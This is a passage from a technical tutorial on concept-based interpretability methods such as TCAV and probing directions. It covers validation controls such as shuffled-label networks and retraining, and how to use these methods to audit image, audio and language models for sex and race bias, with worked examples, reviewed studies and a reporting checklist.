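Suppose, for example, that a layer has one activation for veils and one for blood vessels, and the positive and negative sets differ by (0.33, 1.22), the same imbalance as in the control's training groups. A network trained on those groups could learn to use only the vessels, so its logit would have a gradient of (0, 1). The sensitivity to "veil" is then 1.22, and "veil" scores 1 although the network ignores veils. The score matches the control's label because both contain the same error.

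The matched controls reduce this problem but do not remove it, because their labels came from the same estimates. The audit had a similar weakness because its generator also learned from those estimates. Rahman and colleagues therefore built 12 more controls for three of the signs, using labels from a second model, and the audit passed all 12. They did not run TCAV on these controls. The second model had learned from the same expert-labelled collection, so even this test was not fully independent.

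The researchers tried three ways of choosing concept pictures for TCAV. Two used the estimates, either for all training images or for benign lesions only, and the third used images in which experts had marked the sign as present. Only the first two counted towards the pass rule, and the article gives one combined pass count for them. A control that passed six of eight settings must have passed at least two of the four with each type, so the 11 passes cannot all come from one type. The combined count does not show whether benign-only pictures worked better, or whether the expert-labelled pictures would have led to the same verdicts.

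### A network trained on shuffled diagnoses

Rahman and colleagues also trained a network on randomly shuffled melanoma labels. It could not learn a real relation between the signs and the diagnosis, so its concept effects should be small. They divided its largest concept effect by the median of the largest effects in the real melanoma classifiers, and decided in advance that this ratio should not exceed 0.25. In TCAV, the effect is the mean score minus the mean null score. If the median for the real classifiers were 0.45 and the null mean were 0.5, a ratio of 0.834 would correspond to an effect of 0.375, or a mean score of 0.875, in the network trained on shuffled labels.

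The audit's ratio is far lower, at 0.023, mostly because the shuffled-label network's logits had a standard deviation of only 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers. Dividing each network's effects by the standard deviation of its logits raises the audit's ratio to 0.47, which is also above the limit. TCAV scores do not depend on the scale of the logits, so their ratio stays at 0.834.

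A high score from this network may be correct, because Rahman and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet, which may respond to colour and texture whatever labels they learn next. When they trained 17 more networks on shuffled labels, 11 of the 18 responded most to the pigmentation setting, though weakly. The audit's original pass rule would have accepted four of the 18 as pigmentation controls, so its perfect record for that sign is weaker evidence than it seems. They did not run TCAV on the 17 additional networks.

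The comparison of 16 with 11 also involves fewer independent tests than the numbers suggest, because the four controls for each sign share the same training pairs. Counted by sign, with three of four controls needed to pass, the result is four signs for the audit and three for TCAV. Rahman and colleagues add several other cautions:

- A control's training target is known, but the network may detect it through features that accompany it.
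- The generator's settings are not isolated. The pigmentation setting raised the measured veil by 7.2 standard deviations and pigmentation by 3.2.
- The generated images are only 128 by 128 pixels, and some look unrealistic.
- They wrote the rules for the matched controls after the first audit had failed, and did not register them externally.
- Their TCAV code averages activations over positions, and they did not test difference-of-means directions.

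They accordingly limit their conclusion about TCAV to the implementations and layers they studied.

### Retraining a heart-rhythm network

Retraining can also change a finding when the correct answer is unknown. Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, studied a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second sections of electrocardiograms. They tested three concepts (irregular timing, abnormal beats and closeness to a change of rhythm) at three layers.

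First, they changed the examples used to fit the directions. Irregular timing is typical of atrial fibrillation, so a direction for irregular timing might simply separate sections with the condition from those without. When they refitted the directions using only sections without atrial fibrillation, three of the nine results changed. One reversed sign, one became significant and one stopped being significant.

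They then trained the network four more times with different random seeds and repeated the analysis with the restricted examples. They counted three of the nine results as replicated in all five networks, four as having a significant effect in the opposite direction in at least one retrained network, and two as inconclusive. However, their rule required a result to be significant in the original network, and one of the three was not. The two that met the rule were the positive effects of irregular timing and abnormal beats at the earliest layer.

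Some of the reversals may be small, since each test compared averages over 200 scores. Some may also reflect real differences between networks, since networks trained from different seeds can use a concept differently. The study covers one architecture and 84 recordings, and Jennah and colleagues do not treat their counts as an estimate of how often such reversals occur elsewhere.

### Controls an analyst can afford

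An analyst who has the training data and code can start by retraining the network with another seed and repeating the whole procedure. If a concept's effect had a random sign in each network, two networks would agree half the time and five would all agree one time in 16. A second network can reveal that a finding is unstable, but agreement between the two is only weak evidence that it is stable. The analyst should also compare the sizes of the scores, since a change from 0.52 to 0.48 matters less than one from 0.9 to 0.1.

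A permuted-label model is trained with the same code as the real one, but with the labels shuffled among the training images. If "striped" scores as high for "zebra" in this model as in the real one, the score is not evidence that the real network learned to associate stripes with zebras. One permuted-label model can reveal this problem, but a formal test at the 0.05 level needs at least 19, because the smallest possible p-value with R such models is 1/(R + 1).

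Training a model on the concept itself requires only labelled examples and a network of the same design, not the original training data. Rahman and colleagues used 109 to 190 training pairs per sign to build their second set of controls. The labels should come from a different source than the concept pictures, and the analyst should check that the two training groups are balanced in other features. The control should use the same layer, fitting method and negative pool as the real analysis, because a control that passes with one negative pool does not validate another pool.

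The same approach can test for false positives. For the Elements example, the analyst could train a network to detect triangles using shapes of every colour, so that colour doesn't help, and then compute the score for "red" with the original concept pictures. If "red" still scores high even though changing only a shape's colour doesn't change this network's output, the concept pictures are causing the false positive. The analyst should then replace the random negatives with blue and green triangles before testing the real network.

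## Auditing a model for protected attributes

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as sex or race, on which law or policy restricts decisions. In *Fairness in Deep Learning*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2019) note that a network can discriminate without receiving such an attribute as an input, because surnames, postcodes and the wording of a text can reveal it. They add that the law often prevents developers from collecting attributes such as race. This is one reason concept directions appeal to auditors, who need attribute labels only for the examples that define the direction, not for the people the model makes predictions about.

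### Image classifiers

Kim and colleagues looked for effects of sex and race in GoogLeNet and Inception-v3, which have no classes for sex or race. The positives were pictures of women or of one racial group, from existing collections or an image search. The scores were relative, so the negatives were presumably pictures of men for "female" and, for each of the four racial groups (labelled Latino, East Asian, African and Caucasian), pictures of the other three. The researchers used a t-test to compare the TCAV scores with 0.5. "Female" scored high for the class "apron", and one racial group scored high for "ping-pong ball", where the effect was stronger in layers closer to the output.

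Relative scores for race tend to produce a favoured group whatever the network does. With complement sets, as in the texture example, some group almost always counts towards "ping-pong ball" and another against it. The score ignores how strongly the network responds, so a network that barely responds to race can still get very unequal scores.

Du and colleagues describe a classifier for doctors in which a "not-woman" concept strongly raised the network's confidence, and they conclude that the network discriminates against women. They describe the method as using random counterexamples as negatives. If this example did too, "not-woman" points towards everything in the random pool, including pictures without people, so the result does not isolate a contrast between women and men.

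Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, planted a bias and checked whether TCAV could measure it. They fine-tuned five copies of AlexNet, an older image classifier, to tell doctors from nurses. They varied the share of men among the doctors in the training data and matched it with the same share of women among the nurses. For each sex, they built a concept from 100 positive pictures found by image search, using pictures of the opposite sex as negatives, and they ran ten random experiments. They computed TCAV scores on pictures with equal numbers of men and women.

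| Men to women among training doctors | Accuracy gap between the sexes (points) | "Male" score for doctor | "Female" score for doctor | Score difference, both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 19.4 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.440 |
| 3:1 | 3.7 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.375 |
| 1:1 | 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.065 |
| 1:3 | 9.2 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.325 |
| 0:1 | 25.9 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.345 |

The accuracy gap averages the difference between men and women over the two professions. In the first network, for example, accuracy was 81.0% for male doctors and 62.8% for female ones, but 57.0% for male nurses and 77.5% for female ones. (By the same calculation, the balanced network's gap is 4.0, not the published 2.0.)

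The doctor scores show which sex each network favoured, but the score difference is a poor guide to the size of the accuracy gap. The score difference is slightly larger for the 3:1 network than for the 0:1 network, even though the 0:1 network's accuracy gap is seven times as large. A moderate imbalance in training may be enough to give most sensitivities the same sign, after which the score cannot rise much further.

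There are two reasons to be cautious about these scores. First, directions fitted on the same pictures with the labels swapped should be exact opposites, so the "male" and "female" scores should add up to at most 1. In the table they add up to between 1.49 and 1.71, so the fits must have differed in more than their labels. Second, "male" scored a surprisingly high 0.98 for nurses in the network whose training nurses were all women. This would make sense if the calculation had used the doctor logit for both groups of pictures.

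Tong and Kagal also had trouble with the concept pictures. Kim and colleagues had recommended existing face collections for fairness analysis, but one of these, Labeled Faces in the Wild, worked poorly because it shows heads, while the pictures to be classified showed whole bodies. The replacement pictures showed mostly white people. In a second experiment, on basketball and volleyball players, Tong and Kagal found that this imbalance raised the scores for volleyball but not for basketball, so the "sex" directions were in effect also measuring race.

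### Singers and musical genres

Gebhardt, Kuhle and Bektur (2025), in *Beyond Genre*, audited four audio models that convert music into vectors for other software to use. The positives for "female vocals" were tracks with a female lead singer, and the negatives were other tracks. Within each genre, they used equal numbers of positives and negatives, which keeps genre differences out of the direction. They fitted 500 logistic regressions, each on a balanced quarter of the training data.

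These models have no class logit to differentiate, so Gebhardt and colleagues replaced the directional derivative with a projection. Their score for a genre is the share of its tracks that the concept classifier labels as female, meaning that w·a + b is above zero. Because the test sets are balanced, they expect a score of 0.5 if the genre has no association with the singer's sex, and they test each mean score against that value.

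In MERT, one of the four models, metal, rock and hip-hop scored well below 0.5, while electronic music, R&B and soul scored above it. Classical music had MERT's second-lowest score but scored above 0.5 in the other three models. Since all four models processed the same tracks, the training data for the direction cannot by itself explain this disagreement.

Unlike a TCAV score, a projection score is the fraction of a genre's test tracks that the classifier labels as female. Suppose the metal test set has 50 tracks with female singers and 50 with male singers, and the classifier labels 30 of the first group and 5 of the second as female. The score is 35/100, or 0.35. A perfect classifier would score 0.5 on every genre with equal numbers of women and men, and the score here is lower because the classifier mistakes women for men more often than the reverse. The score can differ from 0.5 by at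 most the classifier's error rate in that genre, so a classifier that is 90% accurate must score between 0.4 and 0.6.

This limit affects how to read two findings. MuQ-MuLan, a model trained partly on text, had the most extreme scores for female vocals, which Gebhardt and colleagues attribute to stronger cultural associations. But it was also the only model whose classifiers averaged less than 80% accuracy, which allowed more extreme scores. For Portuguese lyrics, Whisper, a speech recognition model, had almost perfect accuracy and scores near 0.5. Gebhardt and colleagues take this as a sign that Whisper separates language from genre, but accuracy that high would produce scores near 0.5 anyway.

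The 500 fits also overlap heavily in the data they use. If two fits that each use a quarter of the data have a correlation of 0.25, the formula for overlapping refits implies that 500 fits provide about as much information as four independent ones. The large deviations may well hold for other tracks, but statistical significance is weak evidence that the small ones will.

### Medical notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, studied two Gemma-2 language models. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which expresses a layer's activations as a combination of many learned directions, called latents, only a few of which are active at once. The positive examples were hospital discharge summaries of patients who had reported their race as Black, and the negatives were those of patients who had reported it as white. They used logistic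 regression to find the latent that best predicted race. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, yet this latent predicted it with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger.

The latent was active on phrases such as "African American", but also on "cocaine", "incarceration" and mentions of gunshot wounds. Ahsan and Wallace then strengthened the latent while the models judged whether patients might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and by 80 in the larger. Strengthening latents for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race.

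They describe this as an intervention on race alone, but the latent's other associations make that doubtful. A step that adds "Black patient" may also add "cocaine" and "police", which could raise the predicted risk by themselves. They also chose the strength of the step using a criterion that rewards "yes" answers, so the 51 and 80 points do not estimate the effect of race in ordinary notes.

In a simple task, where the smaller model invented case histories of cocaine abuse, removing the latent reduced the share with Black patients from 88% to 46%. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it to 64%. Removing the latent did not reliably reduce bias on realistic clinical tasks.

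### Hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used race and sex directions to change a model's decisions. To compute each direction, they took the difference in mean activations between texts about two groups, such as white and Black people, and divided each entry by that activation's standard deviation. The texts came from a synthetic dataset that repeats the same scenarios with different names, pronouns or stated attributes, so the negative examples, which were about the other group, closely matched the positive ones in everything else.

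With u as the unit direction and b as the midpoint between the two groups' average projections onto it, the edit replaces the activations v with

v − (v·u − b)u.

If one group has an average projection of 3 and the other −1, then b is 1, and the edit gives every applicant a projection of 1. It removes differences between applicants along u and leaves all other directions unchanged.

Karvonen and Marks measured bias as the difference in interview rates between otherwise identical résumés. With short, simple prompts that warned against bias, four open models had racial gaps below 2 percentage points. Adding details about a real employer raised the gap to as much as 11 points, in favour of Black applicants. After the edit, gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. An edit using the same directions also reduced the gap between nameless résumés that mentioned a historically Black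 college and those that mentioned a mostly white one. This suggests that the directions capture more than names, although they acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige or region.

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) fits a direction for merit rather than a protected attribute. It contrasts résumés that suit a job with résumés from another field, using the same job description for both, and compares the resulting "expertise" scores by race and sex. Steering along a general expertise direction noticeably changed hiring decisions in all the models tested. Race and sex are used only to group the applicants, so the direction need not separate women from men. But the comparison needs equally strong résumés in each group, or a difference in scores could reflect the résumés.

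### Carrying out an audit

An audit starts by defining the attribute and recording who assigned it. In the studies above, "race" can mean what a patient reported, what a name suggests or how somebody sorted a photograph. If an observer labelled the sex of people in photographs, the audit measures the model's response to people who look female to that observer. Labelling errors can also shift the direction. If annotators mistake short-haired women for men, those pictures become negatives and the "female" direction partly reflects hair length. When Gebhardt and colleagues used their directions to rank hip-hop tracks, many of the supposedly male singers who ranked high after the correction turned out to be women.

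Next, the analyst balances the positive and negative sets for age, setting, clothing, source and any other feature that might affect the prediction. Small imbalances matter because the TCAV score is the fraction of examples with positive sensitivity, however small that sensitivity is. Suppose 30% of the female portraits and 10% of the male ones show a kitchen. If the concept vector is the difference between the two sets' means, "kitchen" has a weight of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 in it. If a kitchen raises the "apron" logit by 1 and the person's sex has no effect, every photograph has a sensitivity of 0.2 before scaling, so "female" gets a TCAV score of 1 for "apron".

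The positive examples also need to represent everyone the label covers. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that a medical concept defined on pictures of majority patients may be less meaningful for minority patients. The analyst can check this by measuring the direction's held-out accuracy separately for each age group, skin tone or other subgroup. An overall accuracy of 85% could combine 90% for one group with 60% for a smaller one.

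The analyst then fits the direction against three pools, with the same positives, layer, classifier and set sizes:

- random negatives from the same source as the positives
- opposite-group negatives, without further selection
- matched negatives, from the opposite group but balanced on the listed features.

In the portrait calculation, the same female portraits scored 0.8 against random objects and 0.2 against men, so an analyst who uses only one pool of negatives may report the opposite of what another pool would show. Analysts can avoid favoring the most convenient result by choosing the pools before computing any scores and publishing all the results. They can also run known-target controls with the same pools to check whether the set-up detects a planted dependence on sex.

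### Reading the results

In the table, an effect is a score that clearly differs from the null scores and keeps its sign when the analyst resamples the negative examples.

| Random negatives | Opposite group | Matched | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | None | None | The network may respond to the presence of people, whatever their sex or race |
| Positive | Negative | Negative | The pools answer different questions: a woman rather than no person, and a woman rather than a man |
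| Any | Effect | None | A balanced feature, such as clothing or setting, probably caused the effect |
| Any | Effect | Same sign | The network is sensitive to the attribute or to a proxy that nobody measured |
| Any | None | Effect | Another feature may have masked the effect, or the matched set may contain a new imbalance |
| None | None | None | The audit found no effect, which does not clear the model |

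When matching removes an effect, the analyst still has to decide whether the matched feature is a legitimate reason for the prediction. Clothing might be a fair clue to a profession in a photo library but not in a hiring tool. Matching on clothing tests whether the network responds to sex apart from clothing, but it doesn't test whether the network's response to clothing disadvantages women.

An effect that survives matching could come from the protected attribute or from an unrecorded proxy, because the analyst can match only on recorded features. In medical images, the proxy may be invisible to the people collecting them. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that identify age, sex and race from scans, and its title implies that confounders contribute to that ability. A "race" direction fitted on X-rays could therefore reflect the type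 of scanner or the hospital. Repeating the fit within one hospital would test this explanation.

The absence of an effect also has several possible explanations. The chosen layer may not encode the attribute linearly, or there may be too few examples to find a stable direction. A score near 0.5 can result from opposite effects in different groups, which separate scores by age or occupation might reveal. In the Adult income example, the "female" score varied so much between draws that a single fit could have indicated either a positive or a negative effect.

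### Direct tests of behaviour

The most direct way to look for unequal outcomes is to compare the model's decisions between groups. Du and colleagues give three common measures:

- Demographic parity compares selection rates, often as a ratio that should be at least 0.8. If a model selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio is 0.6.
- Equality of opportunity compares true positive rates, the shares of qualified or ill people whom the model correctly identifies.
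- Predictive quality parity compares accuracy.

Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, applied such a comparison to CLIP, a network that places pictures and texts in a common space. CLIP recognised 37.2% of the male doctors as doctors and 13.4% of the female ones, a gap in true positive rates of 23.8 percentage points. It labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of the male ones. Detecting this problem requires photographs labelled by sex, but not a concept direction.

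Group rates cannot show whether sex itself caused a difference, since the male and female doctors may have worn different clothes. A paired test addresses this by changing only the attribute. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave thirteen language models pairs of résumés that differed in the applicant's signalled sex. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827. It accepted men 1.92 percentage points more often, which implies about 48,000 pairs in total. Ten of the other twelve models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

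Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, ran a larger test with 29 models and 177 occupations. They stated sex, race and disability on each résumé and asked the model to choose between two applicants whose qualifications also differed, so they could compare the effects of labels and qualifications. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, about the same effect as an extra year of education. They selected Black applicants 8% more often than white ones, and disabled applicants 6% less often than others.

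Paired tests also have limitations. A gap can appear or disappear with the prompt, as Karvonen and Marks found when they added details about the employer. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that job advertisements in "agentic" language, which stresses traits such as assertiveness, lowered the scores that six models gave to women, and that "communal" language partly reversed this. A test with only one advertisement could therefore miss a gap. For photographs, a paired test also requires an editing tool that changes a person's apparent sex and nothing else.

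### Why sensitivity is not an unequal outcome

A concept score does not depend on the decision threshold. Suppose a hospital acts on every X-ray whose logit exceeds 0, then raises the threshold to 1. Each group's error rates may change, but every gradient, and therefore every TCAV score, stays the same. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) shows how much can depend on the threshold. Across 117 chest X-ray models, false positive rates differed significantly between race groups within a hospital at the shared threshold, but the AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, did not differ significantly in any of the models.

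Nor does the ease of reading an attribute from a network predict how unequally the network performs. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) fitted classifiers for three attributes to the internal vectors of a chest X-ray model and separately measured the gaps in diagnostic performance, using the area under the precision-recall curve:

| Attribute | AUC for reading the attribute | Performance gap between groups |
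|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.93 | 1.6 |
| Age | 0.82 | 4.1 |
| Race | 0.77 | 8.7 |

The attribute that was easiest to read had the smallest gap. Three attributes in one model cannot establish a general pattern, but they show that ranking attributes by ease of reading can give the opposite order to ranking them by gap.

Even a genuine sensitivity may affect few decisions. If moving from "male" to "female" raises every applicant's logit by 0.01, the TCAV score is 1, but the decision changes only for applicants within 0.01 of the threshold. Conversely, a hiring model might not use sex but reject people with employment gaps. If more women than men have such gaps, the model will select fewer women, even though a "female" direction fitted against men with the same employment histories shows no effect.

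### What a direction adds

A concept direction can help find where in the network an attribute affects the prediction. Yasser and colleagues examined CLIP's 384 attention heads, each of which adds a vector to the representation of a picture. They took concept directions from text instead of labelled pictures, averaging CLIP's vectors for five phrases such as "woman" and "feminine face". They used no negative set, but counted a head as a candidate only if it aligned clearly more with one demographic concept than with any other.

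To test four heads selected for sex, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average over all pictures. Cramér's V, a measure of association between sex and predicted profession that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose by 0.42%. Replacing random heads from the same layers did not have this effect. But the association fell by only about 5%, so most of the bias must lie outside these four heads. The researchers also used the bias measure to set the selection thresholds, which favours a positive result. The heads selected for age had weaker and less consistent effects.

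To find where a protected attribute affects a language model's answer, Wang and colleagues changed one label on a résumé, such as "non-disabled" to "disabled", and recorded how the activations changed at each layer. They took the dot product of this change with the vector that separates the two possible answers. The unchanged résumé serves as the negative example, and it differs only in the label. Comparing Olmo-3-32B before and after it was trained to follow instructions, they found that the final-layer effect shifted by +0.267 for women, +0.440 for Black applicants and −0.083 for disabled applicants, while the effects in early layers barely shifted. The small early values are hard to interpret, because later layers can turn a change that is perpendicular to the answer vector into one that affects the answer.

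Auditors can also use a direction to correct a model. Karvonen and Marks's edit worked on prompts unlike those they used to derive the directions, and it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by only 0.1 to 3.7 points. They judged its success by interview rates. Any such correction must be judged by the model's decisions, because editing one direction may leave other traces of the attribute.

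### Whether to use probes in an audit

Concept probes are most useful when the auditor has full access to the model but no attribute labels for its users. For example, a bank that is not allowed to record its applicants' race could use a separate labelled dataset to fit a direction for race in its model's activations, then test whether the model's output is sensitive to that direction. A probe may also point to an effect that a limited set of paired prompts does not trigger, and it can help the auditor choose which layer to examine after a behavioural test has found a gap.

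Tong and Kagal argue against relying on probes. Collecting suitable concept pictures took about as much work as collecting a labelled test set, and the pictures did not transfer well between tasks. The labelled test set also measures the size of the accuracy gap, which their TCAV scores did not. A probe requires the model's weights, so an outside auditor who can only send inputs to a commercial system cannot use one. The choice of negative examples can also determine the sign of a score, so a company auditing itself could choose negatives that give a reassuring result.

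Most audits should start with direct tests of whether outcomes differ with the protected attribute. Probes are more useful after a difference has been found, when they can help locate its source and design a repair. The direct tests should then be repeated. If the test data has no attribute labels, a probe may be the only available check. A high score is then a reason to obtain labels or build paired inputs, but it does not establish discrimination.

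### Items to report

An audit that uses concept directions should state:

- the attribute, the categories used, who assigned them and on what basis, and whom the categories leave out
- the number and source of the positives, and their composition by age, setting, clothing and other relevant features
- the same details for every negative pool, including how the analyst matched the negatives and which features remain unbalanced
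- the model version, the layer, the fitting method, and whether the statistic uses logits, probabilities or projections
- the direction's held-out accuracy, overall and by subgroup
- the inputs on which the analyst computed the scores, and their composition if known
- the mean and standard deviation of the scores for each pool, the number of negatives per fit, the number of refits and the null scores
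- all concepts, layers and classes tested, including those without a significant effect
- the results of known-target controls with the same pools
- selection and error rates by group at the threshold in actual use, and the results of paired tests, or the reason for their absence
- the conclusion as a contrast, such as "moving from male to female portraits, matched for age and clothing, raises the logit for 'nurse' in 80% of the photographs".
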